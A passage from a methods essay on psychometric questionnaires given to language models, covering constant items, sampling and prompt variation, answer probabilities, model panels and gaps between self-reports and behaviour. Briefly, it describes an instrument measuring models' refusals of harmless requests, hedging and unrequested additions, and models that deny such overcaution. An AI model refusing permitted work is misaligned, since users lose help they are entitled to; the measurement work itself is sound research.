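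A constant item is harder to judge when people's answers to it hardly vary either, as with items on sadistic cruelty. Researchers need a human sample to tell whether the model's answers vary less than people's do.

### What to report

Checklists for this kind of research cover part of what readers need. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners express themselves, asks researchers to report the temperature and other sampling settings, the number of runs, the study design, and all variance components with their intervals. It also warns that very consistent ratings can be hard to analyse with methods that assume raters vary, and that a low temperature does not reduce variance between prompts or between models.

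A persona study should also report the number of constant items for each model, their wording and the answer each one received. The wording lets readers judge what content would be lost if the items were deleted, and the answers show whether the model always chose the respectable option, the midpoint or one end of the scale.

Without the temperature, readers can't tell whether the model gave the answer a much higher probability than the alternatives or greedy decoding hid them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, repeats a recommendation to use deterministic settings for reproducibility. Researchers who follow it should expect more constant items. Lin considers unannounced model updates the greatest threat to reproducibility, which is a reason to also report the exact model version and collection dates.

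How much a constant column can prove depends on the number of personas. If 100 randomly chosen personas all give the same answer, up to about 3% of such personas could still answer differently, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 personas, the limit is about 0.3%. Repeated runs of the same persona don't lower this limit in the same way, so the report should count them separately.

Finally, readers need the results with and without the constant items wherever both exist. In the invented table, the average score is 3.25 and alpha is 0.74 with item D, and they are 3.00 and 0.83 without it. A report should label statistics that don't exist as undefined and state how many there are, rather than counting them as passes, which is how GPT-5.4-mini's seven undefined subscale comparisons were treated.

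## Collecting answers that vary: sampling, prompts, probabilities and model panels

No later treatment of the data can recover differences between personas that the procedure did not record. Researchers who expect constant items can instead change how they collect answers, by sampling repeatedly, varying the prompts, recording probabilities or using many models as respondents. Each method will usually give most items some variance, but the source of that variance depends on the method, and a source that suits one research question can be misleading for another.

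### Repeated sampling

If greedy decoding produces a constant item, the obvious change is to sample at a higher temperature. That may add little variance, as the experiments with Gemini and Qwen2.5 showed. What it does add is within-persona variance. For two items $j$ and $k$ and a randomly chosen persona $P$, the law of total covariance shows how this affects the relation between the items:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,X_k) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,X_k\mid P)] + \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid P],\,\mathbb{E}[X_k\mid P])$$

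The first term is the covariance between items across repeated answers under one persona prompt. It is zero if the researcher sends each item in a separate request, because the random draws are then independent. In that case, sampling increases the variance of the items but not the covariance between them.

Suppose sampling adds independent noise with variance 0.5 to each of items A, B and C in the invented table. The summed item variances rise from 2 to 3.5, and the variance of the total rises from 4.5 to 6. As a result, alpha falls from 0.83 to 0.63, and the correlation between A and B falls from 0.71 to 0.41.

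Every persona answered item D with a 4, but the probabilities behind those 4s may differ between personas. If they do, the sampled answers contain those differences mixed with noise, and averaging many draws per persona makes them clearer. If the probabilities are the same for every persona, sampling works like random jitter, and any correlations between D and the other items are due to chance. A researcher can't tell which case applies from one draw per persona.

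The first term can be nonzero when a model answers all the items in one conversation, as Claude did when it rated Person X's statement.

Repeated sampling suits questions about a single prompt, such as how often users would get each answer. In a comparison of personas, the variance across repeated samples is measurement error.

### Varying the biography and the instructions

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) developed a systematic way to vary prompts. They later extended the work to 18 models, including GPT-4o, and published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

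Every prompt told the model to answer in keeping with a short biography, then gave an introductory phrase, the item and the answer scale. The 50 biographies consisted of everyday statements such as "I like to remodel homes". The introductory phrase and the answer scale each had five versions, with some scales numbered from 1 to 5 and others lettered from A to E. Combining them gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 response profiles, which are the rows of the response table. Each model answered 419 items under every profile, for a total of 523,750 answers. The items came from two personality questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.

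Serapio-García and colleagues calculated how probable each answer option was as a continuation of the prompt and recorded the most probable one, instead of having the models write their answers. This amounts to greedy decoding among the permitted answers, so all the variance came from the prompts. Varying the prompts was nearly always enough to prevent constant items, but for one of the 18 models, the researchers had to remove two items without variance before they could calculate reliability.

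Reliability depended mostly on whether a model had received instruction tuning. For PaLM 62B, a Google model without it, alpha on the five trait scales ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Two instruction-tuned versions of the same size averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Serapio-García and colleagues also checked whether the two personality questionnaires agreed on each trait, and whether they agreed more on the same trait than on different ones. They required a lead of at least 0.40:

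| Model | Correlation on the same trait | Lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (no instruction tuning) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (no instruction tuning) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had excellent reliability but a lead of only 0.28, so its scores on different traits overlapped too much. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė later found the same combination in the subscales of many newer models.

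These reliabilities treat all 1,250 profiles as separate respondents, although the profiles are based on only 50 biographies. If lettered response options made a model agree more with every item, alpha would treat that as a difference between respondents, at least on scales with few reverse-keyed items.

The design allows a correction, because every biography appears with each of the 25 combinations of phrase and scale. A researcher can average each item over the 25 and calculate alpha from 50 rows. A format effect that is the same for every biography then disappears from the comparison. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance due to biographies and $\sigma_{bf}^2$ the variance due to formats that affect some biographies more than others, the variance of the averages is

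$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_{bf}^2}{25}$$

In a further experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues prompted models to show each trait at one of nine levels, using 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". For 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Requests for one trait mostly left scores on the others stable.

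Trait adjectives are the surest way to make personas differ, and they work well for testing whether a model can play a described character. But the researcher decides how far apart the personas are, so the spread of their scores can't be used to estimate the spread in a population. Everyday biographies leave more for the model to decide, but their format may affect the scores as much as their content does.

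### Reordering and rewording

A researcher can also keep the persona fixed and change only how the questions are presented. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues did this with 25 open models in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (March 2026) and collected over two million answers. They used a 44-item personality questionnaire and a 27-item one on dark traits. The models answered the items one at a time in a continuing conversation, mostly at temperature zero, and the researchers repeated this with the items in 250 random orders.

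Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, an item's answers had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and smaller models' answers varied more. A standard deviation of 0.3 would result if one order in ten changed the answer by one point.

Reordering the items helps vary the answers only if the model can see its earlier answers. If each item is sent in a separate request, reordering leaves every prompt unchanged, and at temperature zero the answers barely change. When Tosato and colleagues reworded the questions, keeping the conversation history greatly increased variability in models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in larger models, though they tested only four of the latter.

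The rewording test used 100 paraphrases of each question. Paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering in the four larger models, but there was no clear difference in the smaller ones. Answers also varied less with a Buddhist monk persona than with the standard assistant, and more with a persona with schizophrenia.

All 250 rows from such an experiment describe the same respondent, so a reliability analysis should treat the variance between them as error. A factor analysis would show which items shift together when the order changes. Reordering and rewording are most useful for testing constant items, because an answer that stays at 4 through 250 orders and 100 wordings is better evidence about the model than one recorded in a single format.

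Tosato and colleagues' experiments don't show how variation from the format compares in size with variation between personas. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave 13 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the same two questionnaires under five personas. They also used five equivalent versions of four other parts of the prompt: the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the item and the symbols for the answer options. Each item therefore had $5^5$, or 3,125, prompts. For every prompt they recorded the probabilities of the five answers instead of sampling one.

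On the personality questionnaire, two equivalent prompts for the same persona gave answer distributions that were between 0.50 and 1.05 scale points apart on average, depending on the model. Schwager and colleagues then divided the explained variation among the five parts of the prompt. The artifact share is the part that doesn't come from the choice of persona:

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\sum_{k} R_k^2}{\sum_{k} R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

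where $k$ runs over the four parts that should make no difference. In most models this share was above 50% for most items. It fell as models grew, but for some items it was still above 50% at 14 billion parameters. Task instructions and option symbols usually mattered more than the wording of the persona or the item.

The 50% threshold is stricter than it looks, since it compares four sources of variation with one. If all five parts of the prompt mattered equally, the artifact share would be 80%. The result also depends on the five personas, which came from a general-purpose collection and may contain little about personality. More distinctive personas would lower the share. Schwager and colleagues didn't test large commercial models.

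Even so, the result is a reason not to mix formats just to get rid of constant items. If each persona gets a randomly chosen format, much of the new variance may come from the symbols on the answer scale. Using one format for every persona avoids this, but that format may itself push them all to the same answer. It is safer to give each persona the same set of formats and average the results. Schwager and colleagues also propose such averaging, but they haven't tested whether it brings the answers closer to those of real people.

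### Expected scores

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities don't have to reduce them to one answer. The expected score of an item is the average of the scale points weighted by their probabilities:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Here are two personas whose probabilities differ clearly:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Greedy answer | Expected score | Standard deviation of one sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
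| First persona | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.63 | 0.84 |
| Second persona | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.18 | 0.65 |

Greedy decoding records a 4 for both personas, so the item looks constant even though their expected scores differ by 0.55 points. With one sampled answer from each, the second persona would score higher 49% of the time, tie 38% and score lower 13%. Estimating the first persona's average with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 71 sampled runs.

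The average of repeated samples at temperature 1 approaches the expected score calculated from the model's answer probabilities. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, expected scores and averages over 30 runs correlated at 0.999 for the models that allowed both methods.

Expected scores recover differences between personas that greedy decoding hides, so they are a good choice for comparing personas. They are less suitable for imitating a table of human answers. They lack the random variation in a person's single answer, so they tend to have a smaller spread and higher correlations. They also lose the shape of the distribution. For example, a persona with its probability split evenly between 1 and 5 gets the same score, 3, as one with all its probability on 3.

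Researchers can also read too much into tiny differences. Expected scores of 4.001 and 4.002 give an item a nonzero variance, so software will calculate correlations from them. As with almost constant items, researchers have to check the standard deviation before interpreting any statistic that divides by it.

### When the probabilities are missing or misleading

Many companies don't disclose the probabilities. They were available for only seven of the 25 models in the study with 30 runs, which collected its answers in March 2026. For the other 18, averaging repeated runs is the only way to estimate an expected score.

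The usual calculation also assumes that the model's next token will be its answer. If a model would normally begin with "I would say 4", most of the probability goes to "I", and the five digits may share only a few per cent. Rescaling those few per cent to add up to 1 describes only replies that start with a digit, which the model seldom gives. Schwager and colleagues added formatting rules to their instructions for this reason, but they warn that first-token probabilities can still conflict with the answer a model writes out.

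Probabilities are also harder to use with models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final digit depends on the reasoning before it. When Tosato and colleagues switched reasoning on at temperature 0.6, answers varied more from run to run, yet most of the models for which they had probabilities assigned higher probabilities to their chosen answers. A model could give 4 a probability near 1 after one line of reasoning and give 2 a probability near 1 after another. The probabilities from a single run would then miss most of the variation, so the researcher again has to average over many runs.

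Finally, even when a model's probabilities are available, they may not match how people answer. Forecast probabilities are well calibrated if, for instance, answers given a 30% probability occur about 30% of the time. The softmax formula does not guarantee this for survey answers.

### Models built to output probabilities

Since September 2026, several companies have offered decision models, which return a probability for each point of a rating scale and write no text. In October 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 of them on the 68 items from their earlier audit (*Probable but Not Valid*). Each model answered for 100 real Lithuanian employees, each described by 11 facts such as age, education and position. The main run cost $1.27 for all 14 models.

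They turned the same probabilities into answers in three ways: by rounding the expected score, by taking the most probable answer and by drawing one answer at random. They then scored how closely each item's answers were distributed like people's, and how closely the pattern of correlations between items matched. On both scales 1 is a perfect match. The real answers of the same 100 employees, compared with the full human sample, scored 1.00 and 0.92. Four of the models illustrate what sampling did:

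| Model | Distribution, rounded | Distribution, sampled | Correlations, rounded | Correlations, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Clef | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Decider v1.1 27B | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

Sampling improved the distributions but worsened the correlations for all 14 models. The law of total covariance predicts the worse correlations, because answers to different items are drawn independently once the profile is fixed. Items can therefore vary together only because profiles differ, and the profile accounted for only 2 to 30% of the variance in these models' answers.

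Ordinary language models did better on correlations, with a median of 0.73 for 47 of them. They wrote all 68 answers in one reply, so each answer could depend on the ones before it. One model, GPT-6 Luna, was available in both forms and scored 0.57 when it wrote its answers and 0.34 as a decision model. The prompts and settings also differed, so answering each question separately may not be the only reason decision models scored lower.

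Rounding expected scores can remove the variation they are meant to preserve. The two personas' scores of 3.63 and 4.18, for example, both become 4. In the audit, the standard deviation of rounded answers to a typical item was only 0.24 to 0.59 times that of human answers. Unrounded expected scores had a different problem, because a single component explained 52 to 85% of their variance, compared with 28% for people's answers. The profile seems to have moved a respondent's answers to nearly all items in one direction.

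A control run without profiles showed that variance can be misleading. The deterministic models returned the same 68 answers for all 100 respondents, so every item was constant unless the researchers sampled. Jev 1.13 isn't deterministic, and 100 identical requests produced 99 different sets of rounded answers. A check for constant items might not have revealed that no respondent had been described. The variance in Jev's expected scores was only 2% of the variance with real profiles, compared with 52% for Solar Decide Flash, which is also nondeterministic.

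Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored the probabilities as forecasts of each employee's own answers. As a baseline, they used the answer frequencies of 163 other employees as the forecast for everyone. All 14 models did 6 to 55% worse than this baseline. Most of the error came from the models' average probabilities. For example, on "I usually resist new ideas", Microsoft-Decision-1 had an average expected score of 3.86, while people averaged 1.86. A regression fitted to the 163 employees, using the same 11 facts, improved on the baseline by only 1.0%, so the profiles contained little that a better model could have used.

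Repeated answers from ordinary models were even worse forecasts, by a median of 57%, largely because they varied too little. Their median entropy corresponds to about 1.4 effective scale points, compared with 3.9 for the frequencies of other employees' answers.

The audit supports using decision models for a cheap first estimate of the distribution of a population's answers to each item, provided the researcher averages the probabilities over realistic profiles. It doesn't support using them to check a questionnaire's reliability or factors. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė advise choosing the method for turning probabilities into answers before seeing any results, because each method preserves some properties of the data but not others.

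### Panels of models

If each row of the response table is a different model, an item varies as long as the models answer it differently, even if each model gives the same answer under every persona.

Plisiecki and colleagues used this design with 50 models and no personas. One component explained 47.1% of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores. It correlated above 0.5, in absolute value, with scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires, including ones on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. Models from the same company could score very differently on this component, as Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (−7.5) did.

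Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because it seems partly to reflect how readily a model claims to have experiences. To test this, they asked the models to answer as a typical human. For each item, they divided the variance between models under the neutral prompt by the variance under the human prompt. Items on mental imagery, inner speech and empathy had some of the highest ratios, so the models' answers to them differed mainly under the neutral prompt. A score weighted toward high-ratio items correlated at 0.86 with the component. However, the score and the component both come from the same neutral-prompt answers, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

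Three psychology interns rated the items on six properties without seeing any model's answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items negatively. Social desirability had the stronger association, but all six properties together explained only 22% of the differences between items. The component is therefore partly about claiming inner experience and partly about giving socially desirable answers.

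In a model panel, a shared instruction such as the human prompt can bring the models' answers closer together on some items, so an item that separates models well under a neutral prompt may separate them poorly under a persona prompt.

Other panels use items written for language models. The 300 items in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* concern behaviour such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and adding unrequested detail. To prevent uniform answers, the items avoid "always" and "never" and don't ask a model to admit to doing something "unnecessarily", which models uniformly deny. A better item would be "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

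No item had zero variance within any of the 25 models over 30 runs at temperature 1, which is surprising given how concentrated current models' answers are elsewhere. If a model gives its top answer with a probability of 0.95, all 30 answers will be identical about one time in five, and the study covered 7,500 model-item combinations. Models' answers may be much less concentrated on the new items than on ordinary questionnaires, or the study may use a looser definition of zero variance.

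The study compared models, so it didn't need variance within each model. It used repeated runs to estimate each model's average. The factor analysis gave each of a model's 15 runs a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted once. Repeating the analysis with one average per model, which removes the variation between runs, gave practically the same five factors. Their alphas ranged from 0.93 to 0.97.

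The study then tested whether these consistent differences between models appeared in behaviour. Each model replied five times to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same five factors. Across the factors, the models' questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings. Ratings by a group of three language models, which rated all the replies, correlated much better with people's, at 0.51. The mismatch between questionnaire scores and people's ratings was clearest for caution. People rated Llama 4 Maverick far more cautious than average, but its own answers put it slightly below average. Only wordiness had a sizeable correlation, 0.40, and with 25 models this could be due to chance.

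A table can thus have varying items, stable factors and high alphas while its scores predict little of what the models do. The variance was suited to describing how models differ in their questionnaire answers, but it gave little information about how they differ in use.

Panel size is limited because only so many models exist and those from one company share training methods. When the study left out OpenAI's four models, the wordiness factor changed considerably. A panel also can't show whether personas differ within a model, since an item that separates 25 models well may get the same answer from all of a model's personas.

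### Giving each respondent trait scores

The last design builds the latent trait into the model. *Beyond Persona Prompting*, from November 2026, replaces the written persona with five numbers, one for each of the Big Five personality traits. The researchers kept two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3 8B, unchanged and trained small additional networks to feed the five numbers into them. They trained these networks on 15,775 people's trait scores and answers to 30 items of a 50-item personality questionnaire, and held out the other 20 items for testing.

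To create a synthetic respondent, *Beyond Persona Prompting* draws five trait scores from a distribution with the same averages and covariances as the human scores. For each item, it reads the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 and draws an answer at random. If $\mathbf{z}$ stands for the five scores, independent draws give

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,X_k) = \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid \mathbf{z}],\,\mathbb{E}[X_k\mid \mathbf{z}])$$

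This is the factor model in another form. The trait scores make items vary together, and sampling supplies the variation specific to each item, as $\varepsilon$ does in $x = \lambda w + \varepsilon$. The decision models also sampled each item independently, but their profiles of age, education and position produced little shared variation. Taking the most probable answer instead of sampling would remove the item-specific variation and could make some items constant again.

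On the 20 test items, the factors had an average congruence of about 0.85 with the human factors, roughly twice the value for written personas with the same models. Congruence measures how similar two sets of loadings are. A value of 1 means an identical pattern, and 0.85 is the usual minimum for fair similarity. On a different personality questionnaire, congruence was about 0.80, just below that minimum.

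Some of this success is circular, as the paper acknowledges. The trait scores came from a five-factor model fitted to all 50 items, including the 20 test items, and the correlations between the traits were built in. The stronger evidence comes from four questionnaires not used in training, which cover grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. For each, the trait most closely related to the subject in human research also correlated most strongly with it among the synthetic respondents, and in the right direction.

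This design produces the variance a researcher needs to try out new items on a population with known traits. But it first requires thousands of human answers, and it can't be used to test whether five is the right number of traits, because every respondent starts with five.

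## What identical answers say about a model's traits

GPT-5.4-mini answered "I don't like changes" with a 2 in 552 of 560 draws, across 28 personas. The model may have a strong, stable liking for change that shows through every persona. At least four other explanations would also fit these answers, and each predicts a different result if the researcher changes the question or the setting.

| Explanation | What to try | Result that would support it |
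|---|---|---|
| Strong, stable disposition | New wordings, and tasks in which the disposition should matter | The same tendency appears in all of them |
| Item too easy or too extreme | A version that fewer or more respondents would agree with | The answers spread out |
| Trained or socially desirable reply | An item that hides what it measures, or the same model before post-training | The tendency weakens or disappears |
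| Response habit | A reverse-keyed item | The model gives the same number again |
| Persona prompt with little effect | The answer probabilities under each persona | The probabilities hardly differ |

Some of this evidence already exists for GPT-5.4-mini. The real employees' answers had a standard deviation of 0.83, so the item isn't too extreme for people. Gemini 3 Flash's average answers varied even more between personas from the same set, so the prompts contained enough to change some models' answers. The remaining explanations for GPT-5.4-mini's answers are a disposition, a tendency to give the respectable reply (few employers want staff who dislike change), a habit of choosing low numbers, and a failure to make much use of the persona prompt. Several of these could be true at once.

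### Habits, extreme items and weak personas

A response habit is the easiest explanation to test. From a respondent's average answers to ordinary items ($F$) and to reverse-keyed items before recoding ($R$), Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait level and the response bias as

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale. Suppose a model always answers "I worry about things" with a 4 on a five-point scale. If it answers "I keep my cool" with a 2, the estimated trait level is 4 and the bias is 0. If it answers that with a 4 as well, the trait level is 3, the bias is +1, and the original 4 says nothing about worrying.

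Reverse-keyed items can't detect socially desirable answers. A model that gives the most socially desirable reply to both items would answer 1 and 5. The formulas then return a trait level of 1 and no bias, as they would for a respondent who really is calm. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this and count social desirability as part of the trait.

To test whether an item is too extreme, the researcher needs a version with a different difficulty. Under the Rasch model, 100 personas with trait levels spread evenly from −1 to 1 would have probabilities of saying yes between 0.993 and 0.999 on an item with a difficulty of −6, and all 100 would say yes about three times out of four. On an item with a difficulty of 0, their probabilities would range from 0.27 to 0.73. The identical answers to the easier item would be accurate, but they would show only that every persona is above a very low trait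 level. GPT-4-Turbo's 3,208 denials of sadistic cruelty have the same limitation. Items about milder unkindness, such as enjoying a rival's embarrassment, might have produced some variation.

Answer probabilities help show whether a persona had any effect. If the probability of answering 2 is 0.55 under one persona and 0.95 under another, the persona changed the probability, but greedy decoding hid the change by returning 2 both times. If the probability is 0.97 under both, the persona made no difference to this item. The researcher can then ask the model about something the prompt states outright, such as the persona's age. A correct reply would mean that the model can use the description but nothing in it changes the answer to this item.

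A persona can also take effect only partly. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models wrote personas to match given personality scores, and the resulting populations had average scores close to the originals. When the researchers raised neuroticism or psychoticism (roughly, coldness and aggression) to the maximum, the models tended to soften the result. An item that only very neurotic people agree with could therefore get the same answer from every persona, even when some prompts ask for very neurotic people.

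Some constant answers may reflect a forced choice rather than an opinion. Items such as "I like to go to parties" don't apply to a language model, but if it has to choose a number, it may choose the same one each time. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tracked "NA" responses separately from numbers. Rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning sometimes changed the numbers and sometimes changed how often a model gave a number, and the two effects only partly overlapped. A study that accepts only numbers can't show which answers a model gave only because it had to choose a number.

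### Questionnaire answers compared with replies to users

A disposition is harder to separate from a trained reply, because post-training can create a real disposition. Training a model to be considerate, for example, may make it considerate. To tell the two apart, researchers can check whether the model also acts considerately when nobody is asking about that trait.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this on eight open-weight models. The study first appeared in September 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision. The models answered two questionnaires on values, such as benevolence and power, and two on the Big Five personality traits. Song and colleagues then measured how probable each model found certain replies to 104 real questions, taken from chatbot conversations and from people seeking advice.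 Each question had five candidate replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, which linked many of the replies to particular values or traits. A model's score for a value or trait $v$ is

$$L_v = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_N}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions that have at least one reply linked to $v$, and each $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the linked replies to one of those questions. A model that really favours benevolence should find benevolent replies relatively probable.

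Song and colleagues ranked the values and traits within each model by each method and correlated the rankings:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Values: 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Values: 40-item questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 |
| Values: 21-item questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 |
| Personality: 44-item and 10-item questionnaires | 0.77 |
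| Personality: 44-item questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.26 |
| Personality: 10-item questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.11 |

Two rankings of five traits can correlate strongly by chance, so the personality figures are noisy and the ten values give better evidence. Longer replies have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, but the gap between the two kinds of comparison remained after a correction for length. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so it was reasonable to expect some agreement from the models.

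Each model also gave similar answers to items on the same theme. On the 44-item personality questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variance in a model's item scores, compared with 9% expected by chance. In the reply probabilities, it explained no more than chance. Song and colleagues suspect that the models recognise what an item measures from words such as "forgiving", and rewrote the items to hide it. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewrite, the variance explained fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell less, from 53% to 43%, and the change was not statistically significant.

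The rewriting may have changed the item's difficulty as well as its cues. Saying that you keep a conversation going after everyone else has finished is a stronger claim than saying that you are talkative, so the new item is probably harder to agree with. Anyone who uses this test on a constant item should first have people answer both versions, to check that they are about equally easy to agree with.

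Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which few of the studies of concentrated answers did. Tuning raised the share of variance explained by an item's target value from 42% to 61% on the original values questionnaire, but left it at 45% on the rewritten one. Questionnaire scores on socially approved values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores for the same values and traits based on reply probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. This is fairly good evidence that tuning teaches models a way of answering recognisable questionnaire items that doesn't extend to their other replies, although four pairs are too few for most tests to reach significance.

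The study also gave seven of the models eight demographic personas and compared the resulting changes in the models' values with differences between groups in the European Social Survey. It measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. On the questionnaire, the personas changed the models' values about three times as much as the human groups differ. A persona can therefore add a lot of variance to a response table without making the model's replies more like those of the person described.

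Jung et al. (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, also found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match their behaviour in realistic tasks, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, even direct questions and described scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

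*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which a prompted personality did carry over into social media posts, essays or risky choices. Those prompts described a personality, whereas the failures mostly concern a model's own answers or purely demographic personas. Until someone has checked the model's behavior on a task, the safest assumption is that a constant item describes only how the model answers that kind of question.

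### One respondent or a population

Even if the answer reflects a real disposition, reliability coefficients and factor analysis can't show it. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, describe reliability as the relative consistency of scores. One model without personas is a single respondent, so there are no other respondents to compare it with and no differences for a factor to explain. Its identical answers to each item are what one would expect from asking one person the same question many times.

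Having a model answer as different personas supplies the missing variation, but that variation is between the characters. If a novelist filled in a questionnaire for each of 100 characters, a factor analysis would show which traits the novelist thinks go together, but not whether the novelist is an extravert. Similarly, if every persona gives the same answer to an item, that is evidence of how the model portrays people on that point.

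The choice of simulated people also affects the result. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) gave simulated populations a personality questionnaire based on six traits, but the best solution for the main population had ten factors. A less diverse population produced no factor for honesty and humility. The paper concludes that the apparent consistency reflects both the model and the simulated population, rather than stable psychological traits.

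Some researchers treat a language model as a population of respondents rather than one, because it learns from text by countless people. On this view, each sampled answer could be seen as coming from a different member of that population, so a factor analysis of repeated runs is legitimate. Peereboom and colleagues adopted this view for their tests, partly because nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. Sühr and colleagues left the question open and analysed models both ways.

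The population view suits survey simulation, where the researcher wants to learn about a group such as Singaporeans or Lithuanian employees rather than the model's own character. It has two problems as a basis for psychometrics. First, a respondent has to be the same person from one item to the next, and if each item is sent in a separate request without a persona, nothing links the answers to one respondent. Second, the population changes with the temperature the researcher sets, a dependence that human populations don't have.

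Treating the model as a population doesn't solve the problem with constant items either. GPT-5.4's 60,360 identical answers on immigration would then describe a population in which everyone agrees, which is a clear result but wrong for Singapore.

The remaining option is to treat each model as one respondent in a sample of models. Meyer and colleagues did this because users mostly encounter a model in its default state, although these researchers too consider it unsettled what counts as an individual. In the largest study of this kind, *Personality Without Persons?* (July 2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues assessed five Big Five questionnaires. They found that the original items didn't suit language models well enough, but that adapted items could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

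Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, so a model that scored higher than other models on one nearly always did so on the other three. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that post-training moves scores towards socially desirable traits, which could help to explain both results. If developers all train towards the same good character, models will differ little, and the remaining differences may mostly reflect how far each model has moved towards it.

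A strong common component can exist even when models differ very little. The 3% is therefore consistent with the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, in which a single component explained 47.1% of the variance among 50 models. The 47.1% is a share of the differences between models, while the 3% measures how large such differences are compared with all the variation in scores. Plisiecki and colleagues also standardised the questionnaire scores, which gives every questionnaire the same variance across models however little the models differ on it.

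Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores don't measure human-like personality in language models. In their March paper, *LLMs Aren't Human*, they had listed six features of a personality trait: it is internal, stable over time, consistent across situations, different from one individual to another, relevant to behaviour, and useful as a summary of that behaviour. They found that models fully met none of them. The requirement that individuals differ makes sense for a concept that psychologists developed to compare people. But a tendency that all models share can still be important. If all 244 models encouraged users to stop taking their medicine, nobody could rank the models on this tendency, but people would still need to know about it.

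### Checking one system against a fixed standard

Educational testers faced a similar problem half a century ago. In 1972, Hambleton and Novick's *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests* contrasted tests that rank people with tests that check whether each person has reached a set standard. A university entrance exam is useless if everyone gets the same mark, but a driving test is still useful because it checks whether each driver is safe, and ideally everyone would pass. According to *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, Popham and Husek had already pointed out in 1969 that much of traditional psychometric theory works poorly for tests that check people against a standard.

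Hambleton and Novick treat the check as a decision. Let $\pi$ be the share of all relevant tasks that a student would get right, and $\pi_0$ the required share. If passing someone who falls short costs $a$, and failing someone who is good enough costs $b$, the examiner should pass the student only when

$$a\,P(\pi<\pi_0) < b\,P(\pi\ge\pi_0)$$

In one example, a wrong pass is eight times as bad as a wrong fail, and a student has an 85% chance of meeting the standard. The expected loss is 1.2 for passing the student and 0.85 for failing them, so the student fails. The student would pass only if that chance were above 89%.

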